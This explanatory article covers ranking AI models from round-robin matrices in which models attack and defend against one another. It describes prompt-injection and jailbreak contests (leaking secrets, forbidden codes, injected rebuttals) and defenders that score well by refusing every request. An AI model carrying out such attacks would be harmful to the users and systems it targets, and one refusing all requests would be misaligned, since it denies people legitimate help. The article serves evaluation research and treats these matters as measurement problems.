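# Ranking AI models from round-robin attacker versus defender matchups

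## What is an attacker-versus-defender round-robin, and what does it measure?

An attacker-versus-defender round-robin compares AI models by having them try to make one another fail. Each model attacks every other model, trying to make it fail a stated test, such as keeping a password secret or sticking to a safety rule. Each model also defends, trying to do its own task without failing while another model works against it. The results form a square table of success rates, with attackers as rows and defenders as columns. Sensible methods of turning this table into a ranking can give different orders.

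A round-robin is useful because it tests attackers and defenders together. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that in most work, developers instead tune an attacker against a fixed target or score a defence against a fixed set of attacks. Neither method shows how a particular attacker fares against a particular defender.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents 21 scenarios for testing AI agents. Each scenario gives the defender a job, gives the attacker control of some text, and sets a success test that a program can check. In one scenario, the defender drafts replies to tickets, and the attacker wins if any reply contains a forbidden referral code. A battle is a matchup between one attacker and one defender on one scenario. The attacker can try again after each failure, for up to 15 rounds by default, but the whole battle counts as a single success or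 failure. The attack success rate is the share of battles that the attacker wins.

The full table is called the cross-play matrix, and each entry is a cell. Cells on the diagonal, where a model attacks a copy of itself, are self-matchups, and many designs leave them out. Without self-matchups, a pool of n models has n(n−1) cells, one for every ordered pair, so four models give 12 cells and eighteen give 306.

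Each entrant is a model running inside a harness, the program that builds its prompts, keeps its history and reads its outputs. The harness can greatly affect the results. Jain and colleagues also ran an open competition in which every entrant used the same underlying model, and attack success rates still spanned 26.5 percentage points across the defenders' harnesses and 23.3 points across the attackers'. *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding contest in which one agent hides a bug inside a new feature and another reviews the code without being told that a bug exists. Claude Opus 4.8 came second of eleven entrants in one harness and eighth in another. A table of this kind therefore ranks models only if they all run in the same harness; otherwise, it ranks combinations of model and harness.

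Several lines of research now produce such tables. Jailbreak studies test whether one model can get another to comply with harmful requests, and one of them, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025), covered more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Other tables come from agent-security contests like the one above, puzzle duels such as *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026), in which models write puzzles for one another to solve, and hidden-role games such as *Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025), in which one impostor tries to fool four crewmates.

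Some contests assign attack and defence to different entrants. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes security tournaments in which five university teams built attackers and another five built defenders. Organisers can rank each group, but they can't identify the best all-rounder because no entrant both attacks and defends.

### How it differs from a chess tournament

In a chess round-robin, both players have the same goal and nearly the same means of reaching it. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran one for language models in *Game Arena*. Each pair played 40 games, and each model played White in 20 of them to neutralise the advantage of moving first. With colours balanced, one number per pair is enough, because if a model scores 70% against an opponent, the opponent has scored 30%. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, write this as p_ij +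 p_ji = 1, where p_ij is the probability that i beats j.

In a cross-play matrix, the rate at which X breaks Y and the rate at which Y breaks X come from separate battles and measure different abilities, so neither determines the other. Both can be low, or both can be high if the two models attack well and defend badly. Swapping colours in chess cancels out the advantage of playing White, but swapping roles here produces a second measurement.

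Attackers also never face each other, so no battle directly shows which of two attackers is better. They have to be compared by their results against defenders that both have faced. Defenders are compared in the same way, by their results against shared attackers.

Results also reflect the role advantage, the built-in edge that one role has whichever models play it. Crewmates won 60.6% of the 640 games that Idziejczak and colleagues ran. The best impostor among their eight models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, won 51.3% of its games in that role, which would have been well below average for a crewmate. A win rate therefore means little unless the role is known. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues met a related problem in Werewolf, another hidden-role game, where a model's raw win rate depends on both its skill and the luck of the roles it drew. A full round-robin removes that luck because every model plays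 both roles equally often, but the role advantage still affects the win rates.

### How it differs from a fixed benchmark

In some ways the round-robin is more like an ordinary benchmark, in which every model attempts the same fixed set of tasks. Balduzzi and colleagues treat benchmark results as a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. In the simplest pattern, each score equals the model's skill minus the task's difficulty. A cross-play matrix has the same shape, but opposing models replace the tasks, so attackers are tested against defenders and defenders against attackers.

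But these questions change with the pool. A model's score on a fixed benchmark stays the same when a rival is tested, but in a round-robin, one strong new attacker can worsen every defender's average even if the defenders haven't changed. The effect can be large. Minn and colleagues tested one fixed solver on bugs written by several versions of one model family. The solver failed on 42.9% of the newest version's tasks, compared with 4.0% of the older versions' tasks.

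The main attraction for Minn and colleagues is that the entrants write the tasks, so the contest can get harder as the entrants improve. The tasks of a fixed benchmark, by contrast, leak into training data, and strong models eventually solve nearly all of them. But scores in a round-robin are relative to the pool. If a defender resists 95% of attacks, that may be because the attackers in the pool were weak. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker model can only find what it is able to generate, and that some models refuse to attack. A low attack success rate in one cell could therefore mean that the defender is strong, that the attacker is weak, or that the attacker is unwilling. The rest of the row and column helps distinguish these explanations, because it shows how that attacker did against other defenders and how that defender did against other attackers.

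The matrix also doesn't show whether a defender is useful. A model that refuses every request is hard to trick, so the top-ranked defender may be the least helpful model in the pool. Organisers therefore have to measure usefulness separately, and some do. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the second year of its contest says developer teams will be ranked on how useful their coding systems are as well as how well they resist attack.

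### Odds and log-odds

Most methods for ranking from a cross-play matrix work with odds instead of percentages. If an attacker succeeds with probability p, its odds of success are p/(1−p), the number of successes to expect for each failure. A success rate of .50 gives odds of 1, .75 gives 3, and .90 gives 9.

A rise in success rate from .50 to .75 is larger in percentage points than a rise from .75 to .90, but both triple the odds of winning. Odds are usually the more sensible scale for contests, because success rates are compressed near 0 and 1. An attacker that already wins 90% of its battles can gain at most ten points, however much it improves.

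Log-odds, also called the logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. The three rates above have log-odds of 0, 1.10 and 2.20, so a tripling of the odds always adds 1.10. Rates below one half mirror those above it: .25 has log-odds of −1.10 and .10 has −2.20. (A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, which is a nuisance in small cells where the attacker never won or never lost.)

Each AI model has an attack strength α, which raises its log-odds of success when it attacks, and a defence strength δ, which lowers the attacker's log-odds when it defends. In the simplest statistical model of a battle, the log-odds that attacker i breaks defender j are α_i − δ_j.

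### A four-model example

Suppose there are four models, P, Q, R and S, each with an attack factor and a defence factor fixed in advance. The odds of a successful attack are the attacker's attack factor divided by the defender's defence factor. The logarithms of these two factors are α and δ, respectively.

| Model | Attack factor | Defence factor |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 27 |
| Q | 3 | 1/3 |
| R | 1 | 1 |
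| S | 3 | 3 |

When Q attacks P, the odds are 3/27, or 1/9, which is a success rate of .10. When S attacks Q, the odds are 3 divided by 1/3, or 9, which is a rate of .90. In logarithms, Q's attack strength is 1.10 and P's defence strength is 3.30, and the difference of −2.20 is the log-odds of .10, as it should be. Filling in every cell this way, without self-matchups and with rates rounded to two decimals, gives the cross-play matrix:

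| Attacker ↓ / Defender → | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | – | .75 | .50 | .25 |
| Q | .10 | – | .75 | .50 |
| R | .04 | .75 | – | .25 |
| S | .10 | .90 | .75 | – |

The two models' success rates against each other don't have to add up to 1. Q breaks S in half of its attacks and S breaks Q in nine out of ten, so their rates add up to 1.40. The rates for P and R add up to 0.54.

In a real contest, people have only a noisy version of the second table and must estimate the strengths in the first. This example starts from known strengths, so anyone can check a method's output against the right answer. It is also easier than a real contest because no attacker is unusually good against one particular defender and the results have no noise, so chance can't explain a wrong order.

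### Ratings, rankings and four questions

A rating gives each model a number, while a ranking only puts the models in order. *Rankings Versus Ratings* (2015), a post on the computer-science blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, stresses that a rating always yields a ranking (perhaps with ties), but not the reverse. Its example is the old scoring system in figure skating, which reduced each judge's marks to an order of skaters, regardless of how far ahead the leader was.

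Ranking the four models loses the same information. Their true order as defenders is P, S, R, Q, but that order doesn't show how uneven the gaps are. The defence factors are 27, 3, 1 and 1/3, so an attacker's odds against S are nine times its odds against P, while each later step down the list only triples the odds. As attackers, Q and S are exactly level, and so are P and R, so a ranking with four separate places would show differences that don't exist.

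The right ranking depends on its purpose, and people may want at least four different things from the same matrix. Someone choosing a model to probe other systems for weaknesses needs the best attacker, while someone deploying a model among hostile users needs the best defender. In the example, Q and S attack best, but P defends best. Different models also led the two roles in the tournament that Minn and colleagues ran. The overall winner, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, was the strongest solver and repaired 98.3% of the bugs it reviewed. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8, was the strongest task writer and won 27.3% of its turns in that role.

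Many leaderboards are meant to answer a third question, which model is best overall. Answering it from the matrix requires first deciding how much weight to give attack relative to defence. P is far harder to break than S, but S has three times P's odds of success when attacking any given defender, so which model is better depends on that weighting.

The fourth question is which model is safest against the worst attacker it might meet. The answer depends only on the highest attack success rate in each defender's column. Panfilov and colleagues judge their targets this way because, they argue, a single strong attacker is enough to breach an application. A defender that resists nine attackers but fails badly against the tenth can have a good average and still be a poor choice for anyone who expects to face the tenth.

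## When do two success rates in the table mean the same thing?

A rate of .25 often means different things in different parts of the matrix, but all four of those questions depend on it meaning the same thing everywhere. One attacker may have had fifteen tries and another only one, or the judge may have been harsher on one defender than on another, and either can look exactly like a difference in skill.

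In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. They argue that a comparison is sound if the two probabilities are answers to the same question and the procedure measures both accurately. Their analogy for an unsound comparison is a drug trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. Enrolling more patients would make both numbers more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

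Each success rate in a cross-play matrix estimates the probability that a given attacker beats a given defender under a specific mix of scenarios, attempt limit, set of memories and harness. If any of these conditions differs between two cells, their success rates measure different things. Judge errors also distort the rates, as do refusals to attack if the aim is to measure skill.

### A controlled three-by-three matrix

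Jain and colleagues held most of these conditions fixed in the main experiment of *Adaptive Adversaries*. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including themselves, on 21 scenarios. Each pair fought five battles per scenario, which made 105 battles per cell and 945 in total. Every pair used the same harness and had up to 15 rounds. The attacker could see its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring program, while the defender started every round with no memory of the previous ones. The table shows the attacker's wins, with success rates in brackets.

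| Attacker ↓ / Defender → | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15 (14.3%) | 16 (15.2%) | 22 (21.0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 (2.9%) | 7 (6.7%) | 7 (6.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 (6.7%) | 7 (6.7%) | 24 (22.9%) |
| All attackers (315 battles per defender) | 25 (7.9%) | 30 (9.5%) | 53 (16.8%) |

When matchups of a model against itself are included, Gemini has the worst defensive record, and chance could easily explain the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4. But nearly half of Gemini's losses were to its own attacks. Without the self-matchups, Opus lost 10 of 210 battles, GPT-5.4 lost 23 and Gemini lost 29, so GPT-5.4 is closer to Gemini than to Opus.

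### The mix of scenarios

Each cell pools 21 scenarios, and the defenders rank very differently from one scenario to another. In one scenario, the defender is a coding assistant whose context contains a previous user's secret. Opus leaked the secret in 9 of 15 battles, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini each leaked it once. In another, the defender decides which papers a conference accepts, and the attacker controls an author's rebuttal. Gemini wrongly accepted the paper in 8 of 15 battles, and the other two never did.

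Jain and colleagues reran both scenarios with 60 battles per defender, split evenly among the three attackers. On the secret, Opus lost 30 battles, GPT-5.4 lost 6 and Gemini lost 3. On the paper, they lost 0, 1 and 26. The researchers then ran another 60 battles per defender with Opus as the only attacker, and the losses, in the same order, were 38, 14 and 12 on the secret and 0, 1 and 47 on the paper. They had chosen these scenarios because the first results looked striking, but the contrast appeared again in both reruns. An organiser could therefore put either Opus or Gemini last by choice of scenario.

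A single scenario out of 21 can change the ranking. The support-ticket scenario from the previous section produced 30 of the 108 successful attacks (8 against Opus, 13 against GPT-5.4 and 9 against Gemini). Without it, Opus and GPT-5.4 would be tied at 17 losses each. Success rates are therefore comparable only if every cell uses the same scenarios in the same proportions, and even then the ranking holds only for that mix.

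### The number of attempts

Over 15 rounds, Jain and colleagues measured success rates of 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% against Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the battles ended. If they had scored only the first round, the rates would have been 0%, 0% and 1.0%.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts, although the attack hasn't improved.

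Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave two attack methods different numbers of attempts. It reported success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one, but the new method took the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older one had a single response. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

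A bigger attempt budget can change the order of the defenders as well as raise the success rates. The order would stay the same if each defender were equally easy to break on every scenario, but defenders differ in how their weaknesses are spread. Suppose one defender fails half of all attempts on one scenario in ten and never fails elsewhere, while another fails 1% of attempts on every scenario. With one attempt per battle, the success rates are 5% and 1%. With 15 attempts they are 10% and 14%, so the order reverses.

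The three-model matrix contains a crossing of this kind, although the counts are too small to rule out chance. After ten rounds, attackers had beaten Opus 23 times and GPT-5.4 21 times; after fifteen, the totals were 25 and 30. Nguyen and colleagues saw a much larger reversal between two attack methods. When one had up to 25 responses per request and the other had one, the first led by 64% to 32%. When both had at most five, the second led by 66% to 16%. (The change also cut the first method's parallel searches from five to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.)

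All battles in a matrix should have the same round cap. Publishing success rates at several caps also helps, because the models may rank differently at round 15 than at round 5.

### Memory

An attacker with 15 attempts is far more likely to win if it can see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies. Jain and colleagues compared attackers with and without this history on three scenarios, giving both 15 attempts. The attackers with the history won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none.

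A harness can accidentally let some models keep more of their history than others. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against a deliberately vulnerable server. The harness kept the full history for the one model running locally, but only the opening messages and the ten latest ones for the three cloud models. A tactic that relies on earlier findings appeared in 57% of the local model's runs and in none of Claude's or Gemini's. Erdem couldn't tell whether this gap came from the models themselves or from how much history they kept.

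Memory helps defenders too, but how much depends on the scenario. When Jain and colleagues let defenders remember earlier rounds, Opus's success rate as an attacker fell from 57.4% (31 of 54) to 31.5% (17 of 54). Most of the drop came from a scenario about meeting notes, where Opus went from 13 wins in 18 battles to 1. On the paper-acceptance scenario, it won 5 of 18 with or without defender memory. So if some cells in the table used defenders with memory and others didn't, no single correction would make their success rates comparable.

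### The harness and its prompt

In the open competition that Jain and colleagues ran on a single underlying model, attack success rates ranged from 5.7% to 32.2% across the defenders' harnesses, a spread of 26.5 points. These rates exclude 838 battles in which the defender's software failed. The original competition records counted those failures as attacker wins, which widened the spread to 44.7 points. A ranking should count crashes separately, because otherwise it partly measures whose software was more stable.

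Using one harness for every model removes this problem, but the choice of harness can still help some models more than others. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to every defender's prompt, telling it to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Opus was the attacker in six scenarios, and each defender fought 90 battles under each prompt. The added paragraph reduced Gemini's losses from 58 to 27, GPT-5.4's from 28 to 24 and Opus's from 24 to 19. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 shrank from 30 losses to 3. Much of the original gap therefore depended on the prompt lacking that instruction.

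When a defender consists of a model and a separate filter, its success rate doesn't show which of them stopped the attacks. Shen and colleagues tested a minimal filter that never blocked an attack or altered a reply in thirty rounds, yet had a perfect defence rate because the model behind it refused every attack. They now also report how often the filter itself intervened. The weakest of their filters lost none of its rounds in front of one model and 70% in front of another.

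### Live attacks and recorded attacks

Replaying the same recorded attacks against every defender may not make their success rates comparable, because an attack that beat one model may rarely work on another. Jain and colleagues took the attackers' inputs from 62 battles they won and replayed each sequence three times against each of the three models. The sequences succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two.

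A recorded set of attacks is biased against whichever model the attackers practised on. The attacks also transferred unevenly between models. Sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Recorded attacks are useful for checking whether a known weakness persists, but their success rates don't belong in the same table as rates from live battles.

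### Attackers that refuse to attack

An attacker that declines to attack loses the battle, so an unwilling model can look like a weak one. In preliminary tests reported in *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Refusal rates also differ between model families. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which trains one model in both roles, reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 25.27% of the time as an attacker, while Qwen models did not refuse.

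In the four-model example, Q and S have equal attack strength. If S refuses a quarter of its battles at random, its success rate against R falls from .75 to .56 while Q's stays at .75, so S looks like the weaker attacker.

Refusal also differs from a lower attack strength α, which would reduce S's log-odds by the same amount against every defender. Refusing a quarter of the time reduces them by 0.32 against P, where the success rate falls from .10 to .075, but by 1.47 against Q, where it falls from .90 to .675. However good the attacker is, no success rate in its row can exceed .75, and this limit reduces the log-odds most where the attack would almost always have worked.

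Attacker refusals can also distort the defenders' ranking if they happen more often against some defenders than others. In Owiredu-Ashley's pilot of 15 conversations, the attacker refused three times, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro, which therefore faced fewer attacks than it should have. Three refusals are too few to show a pattern, but they illustrate how a defender can rank higher because the attacker refused to attack it.

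In the three-model matrix, GPT-5.4 was the least successful attacker, with 17 wins in 315 battles. All 17 came from three scenarios, including 8 from a scenario where Opus had no wins. The win counts don't show whether GPT-5.4 tried and failed on the other 18 scenarios or declined to try.

Organisers can record refusals separately and publish two rates, one over all battles and one over the battles in which the attacker actually tried. The first is more useful to someone who plans to use the model unmodified. The second is closer to a measure of skill, but it is still imperfect because a model that refuses the most harmful scenarios is scored on a different set of scenarios from its rivals. In their study of more than 600 pairs, Panfilov and colleagues instead removed the attackers' refusals beforehand.

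The logs need checking before anyone counts a failed turn as a refusal. An earlier draft of Erdem's study reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude Sonnet 4. A later audit found that the supposed refusals were error messages from an overloaded service, which had cut short 39 of Claude's 100 runs. The other 61 runs all succeeded. Claude's success rate was therefore 61% if the interrupted runs counted as failures and 100% if they were excluded. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate was 85%, so which model had the higher rate depends on how those runs are treated. Excluding them isn't entirely fair either, since a longer run has more chances to hit an error.

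### Defenders that refuse everything

Refusal has the opposite effect on a defender's score. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) show in *The Attacker in the Mirror* that a defender can still refuse everything when both sides play perfectly. In their game, an attacker writes a prompt and a defender responds. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe response, zero or more for a safe one, and zero for a refusal. The attacker receives the negative of the defender's score.

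A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. One example is a defender that refuses every prompt and an attacker that sends only prompts for which no answer has a positive expected score. The attacker can't gain by changing its prompts, because the defender would refuse those too and the score would still be zero. The defender can't gain by answering, because an answer earns at best zero and may earn −1.

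An ideal defender would handle every malicious prompt safely and every harmless prompt helpfully. Against it, the attacker's best strategy is to send only malicious prompts, and the defender again scores zero. The game gives the useless defender and the ideal one the same result because an attacker trying to win has no reason to send the harmless prompts that would distinguish them. In a cross-play matrix, both defenders would also have a column of zeros, however many attackers entered.

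Testing defenders on ordinary tasks as well and reporting both results solves this problem. La Malfa and colleagues did this for a small Qwen model before and after two kinds of safety training. Before training, attacks succeeded 28.2% of the time on one benchmark, and the model complied with 96.0% of harmless requests on another. Training a single set of weights in both roles reduced those figures to 23.4% and 93.2%. Training separate add-on weights for each role reduced them to 12.2% and 95.2%. The second method did better on both measures, so some of the helpfulness lost with the first method was unnecessary for its gain in safety.

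Strong defence and usefulness went together in some of the competition entries too. Jain and colleagues found that the best defender's harness lost 5.7% of its battles and passed 96.7% of ordinary requests at the first attempt, while another lost 18.3% and passed only 70.8%. Across all the teams, attack success and performance on ordinary tasks were almost uncorrelated, although the ordinary tasks used different scenarios and were sometimes run on earlier versions of the harnesses.

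Requiring the defended service to keep working can also change which role looks stronger. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) ran contests between hacking agents in which defenders patched their systems successfully 54.3% of the time and attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time. When a patch counted only if the service stayed available, the defenders' rate fell to 23.9%, below the attackers' rate.

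### Errors by the judge

Even when both sides play their roles properly, something has to decide who won. Often that is another language model, and its mistakes may fall more heavily on some defenders than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect. Let p be the true attack success rate, h the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the observed rate is

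h × p + f × (1 − p).

In their example, half of the attacks against each of two systems truly succeed, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from both. The observed success rates are .46 for the first system and .60 for the second. These figures imply that the judge counts 76% of successful attacks (h) and 16% of failed attacks (f) as successes for the first system, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The observed rates differ despite equal accuracy because the judge's errors are mostly missed successes for the first system and mostly false successes for the second.

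False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they are against strong defenders. If the true success rate p is .05 and the detection rate h is .90, raising the false positive rate f from .01 to .10 lifts the observed rate from about .05 to .14. If the false positives come from a defender's style of answering, they occur whichever model is attacking and raise that defender's whole column. Averaging over attackers or running more battles doesn't remove this error.

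In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. They ran eight automated judges on the same responses from Llama-2 and Llama-3. A human annotator counted successful attacks in 4.2% of Llama-2's responses and 5.0% of Llama-3's. One judge gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama-3 look safer, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look less safe. The first judge missed 16 of Llama-3's 26 real failures, mostly fake news and fake reviews. The second flagged 34 harmless responses from Llama-3, nearly all of them refusals that mentioned the dangerous subject. The other six judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other.

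Judge errors can change the success rates across a whole row as well as down a column. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for a family of translation-based attacks with a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with a judge that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor harmful help.

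If people label a sample of each defender's battles by hand, they can estimate h and f separately for each column and rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

p = (observed rate − f) / (h − f).

With this correction, both systems in the earlier example score .50, as they should. But the correction magnifies random error because it divides by a number smaller than 1, so it can't replace a good judge.

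Two success rates don't mean the same thing if they count success differently. Jain and colleagues judged success with fixed programs, most of which looked for forbidden content in particular parts of the defender's output. When they also counted forbidden text that appeared anywhere, including inside a refusal, losses rose from 25 to 48 for Opus, from 30 to 34 for GPT-5.4 and from 53 to 70 for Gemini. Opus went from slightly better than GPT-5.4 to clearly worse. In many of the added cases, the defender merely repeated text that the attacker had supplied, which breaks a rule against printing it but doesn't reveal a secret.

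Researchers also have to settle the definition of success before the battles start, because a battle stops once the program records a success. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave rates of 8.3%, 11.1% and 19.0% for the same 945 battles, or 121 attacker wins instead of 108. Thirteen battles had stopped early because of events that the final definition doesn't count as successes, and nobody can know whether the attackers would have won them in the remaining rounds.

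## Is it enough to average each model's success rate?

Once the cells are comparable, the simplest way to rank the models is to average each attacker's row and each defender's column. The averages are easy to interpret, since a row average is the chance that the attacker beats a defender drawn at random from the pool. Anyone can recompute them, and they don't rely on a statistical model being right.

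If some cells contain more battles than others, it is better to average the cells' success rates than to pool all the battles. Suppose an attacker wins 9 of 10 battles against a weak defender and 9 of 90 against a strong one. Its two rates average 50%, but its pooled rate is 18%, mostly because it fought the strong defender more often.

If every attacker faces every defender the same number of times, averaging ranks the attackers in the same order as the additive model from the first section, in which the log-odds of success are α_i − δ_j. In that model, a stronger attacker has a higher chance of beating each defender, so its average over them is also higher.

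This also holds when someone estimates the strengths from noisy results by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the strengths that make the observed results most probable. In the fitted model, each attacker's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Since all attackers faced the same defenders equally often, an attacker with more wins gets a higher estimated α. Fitting the model shows how large the gaps are in log-odds but can't change the order.

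### Ranking by counting wins

*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) also gives a general argument for simple counting. It studies contests in which each comparison has one winner. Item i beats item j with probability M_ij, and item i's score, τ_i, is the average of M_ij over all n items. Each pair has r chances to meet, and each meeting takes place with probability p. The task is to find the k items with the highest scores.

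If the gap between the k-th score and the next one down is at least 8√(log n / (npr)), ranking items by their number of wins finds exactly the right k items, with an error probability of at most 1/n¹⁴. If the gap is only a seventh of √(log n / (npr)), any method will fail at least one time in seven in some contests.

Counting wins is therefore optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant is large. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 56, which corresponds to a factor of about 3,100 (56²) in the number of battles needed. In a small pool, another method could do noticeably better.

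Shah and Wainwright also used simulations to compare counting with a method designed for the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a single strength. The task was to find the top 125 of 500 items. Counting found the right items whenever the gap was large enough. The Bradley-Terry method did equally well on data that fitted its assumptions, but failed when they added a single item that always beat one quarter of the others and always lost to the rest. It also took at least 100,000 times as much computing time.

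This robustness comes partly from how Shah and Wainwright define the true ranking. They define it as the order of the average win probabilities, which is exactly what counting wins estimates. Their result doesn't show whether the average is the right basis for ranking.

Their setting is also more like chess than an attacker-versus-defender contest. They assume that M_ij + M_ji = 1, that every item has a one-half chance of beating itself, and that comparisons are missing only at random. They leave open what happens when only particular pairs are observed. In a cross-play matrix without self-matchups, the diagonal cells are always missing, which can put the attackers in the wrong order.

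### The missing self-matchups

When a contest leaves out self-matchups, each attacker faces a different set of defenders. The best defender has an advantage as an attacker because it never has to attack itself. The four-model example shows how much this can matter:

| Attacker | True attack factor | Average without self-matchups | Success rate against itself | Average with self-matchups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
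| P | 1 | .500 | .04 | .384 |
| Q | 3 | .450 | .90 | .563 |
| R | 1 | .345 | .50 | .384 |
| S | 3 | .583 | .50 | .563 |

Without self-matchups, P ranks above Q, although Q has three times P's odds of success against R and S, the two defenders they both attack. This is because P and Q also attack each other, and P is the hardest target while Q is the easiest.

The same bias gives equally strong attackers different averages. Q and S have the same attack factor, but they average .450 and .583. P and R are also equal, but they average .500 and .345. This example has no noise, so running more battles wouldn't help. Averaging log-odds instead of percentages doesn't help either, since P's average would be 0 and Q's would be −0.37.

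A short formula gives the size of the bias. Let A_i be attacker i's average with the self-matchup included, and let p_ii be its success rate against itself. In a pool of n models, leaving out the self-matchup changes the average to

A_i + (A_i − p_ii) / (n − 1).

P gains .116 and Q loses .113, which is enough to reverse their order. In a pool of eighteen models with the same values of A_i and p_ii, P would gain only .02 and Q would lose .02, so Q would stay well ahead. The bias is therefore mainly a problem in small pools, or between attackers that are nearly level. (It also makes good defenders look like better attackers, which can distort a test of whether the two skills go together.)

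Chess players never face themselves either, but this doesn't bias their ranking, because a player's expected score against a copy of itself is one half, however good the player is. Leaving that game out therefore removes the same amount from everyone's total. In the attacker-versus-defender example, the omitted success rates range from .04 to .90, so the amount removed differs between models.

Defenders' averages have the same problem with the roles swapped, because the strongest attacker never has to defend against itself. In the example, the column averages are .08 for P, .33 for S, .67 for R and .80 for Q, which still rank the defenders correctly. The bias is smaller than for attackers because the attack factors differ by at most a factor of 3, while the defence factors differ by a factor of 81.

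In the three-model matrix from the previous section, however, this bias accounts for a large gap. Without self-matchups, Opus 4.6 lost 4.8% of its battles as a defender and GPT-5.4 lost 11.0%. But Opus was by far the strongest attacker, and of these two defenders, only GPT-5.4 had to face it. Both faced Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat each of them 7 times in 105 battles. The whole gap therefore comes from their attacks on each other, in which Opus beat GPT-5.4 16 times and GPT-5.4 beat Opus 3 times.

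### Three ways to remove the bias

The most direct remedy is to run the self-matchups, which adds only n cells to the n(n − 1) already in the table. In the four-model example, Q and S then get the same average, and so do P and R, as they should.

The drawback of including self-matchups is that a model may be unusually good or bad at attacking itself. In the matrix that Jain and colleagues published, Gemini won 24 of 105 battles against itself and 7 of 105 against each of the others. Against GPT-5.4, Gemini's odds of success were about 0.4 times those of Opus. Opus beat Gemini 22 times, so at the same ratio Gemini would have beaten itself about 10 times. Including the self-matchup raises Gemini's average as an attacker from 6.7% to 12.1%, and much of that increase may come from Gemini being especially good at finding a weakness in itself.

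Another remedy is to compare two attackers only on the defenders that both have faced. P averages .375 against R and S, and Q averages .625, so Q ranks higher. Q and S have identical rates against P and R, as do P and R against Q and S. This method needs no extra battles, but it discards some of the results, and in a pool of three, each pair of attackers shares only one defender. Since each comparison uses a different set of defenders, the comparisons can also contradict one another in real data, with X ahead of Y, Y ahead of Z and Z ahead of X.

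The third remedy is to fit a statistical model with separate attack and defence strengths, which accounts for the opponents each entrant faced. In the four-model example, it would recover the true strengths exactly. With real data, its accuracy depends on the assumption that those two strengths explain most of the results.

Some contests avoid the problem by having one group of entrants only attack and another only defend. Every attacker can then face every defender, so no cells are missing.

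### Mean, worst case and union

Even with a complete table, averaging a row or column assumes that every opponent is equally likely, as Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022) point out in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*. That is the right assumption if nothing is known about who will attack, but real opponents tend to choose their strongest strategies. The mean also depends heavily on which models are in the pool. For example, adding clones of one defender changes every attacker's average.

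The worst-case rule scores each defender by the highest rate in its column. This score depends on only one cell, so it is sensitive to luck. Suppose ten attackers each have a true success rate of 10% against a defender, and each fights 20 battles. The chance that at least one of them scores 20% or more is about 76%.

The union rule counts a scenario as lost if any attacker succeeds on it, so the result depends on how much the attackers' successes overlap. If four attackers each succeed on 25% of scenarios, the share of scenarios lost is 25% if they all succeed on the same ones and 100% if they never overlap. Adding attackers can raise this share but not lower it.

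The results that Jain and colleagues published for each scenario allow all three rules to be applied to the same 945 battles, with self-matchups included:

| Defender | Mean loss rate | Loss rate against worst attacker | Share of scenarios lost at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 14.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 15.2% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.8% | 22.9% | 57.1% |

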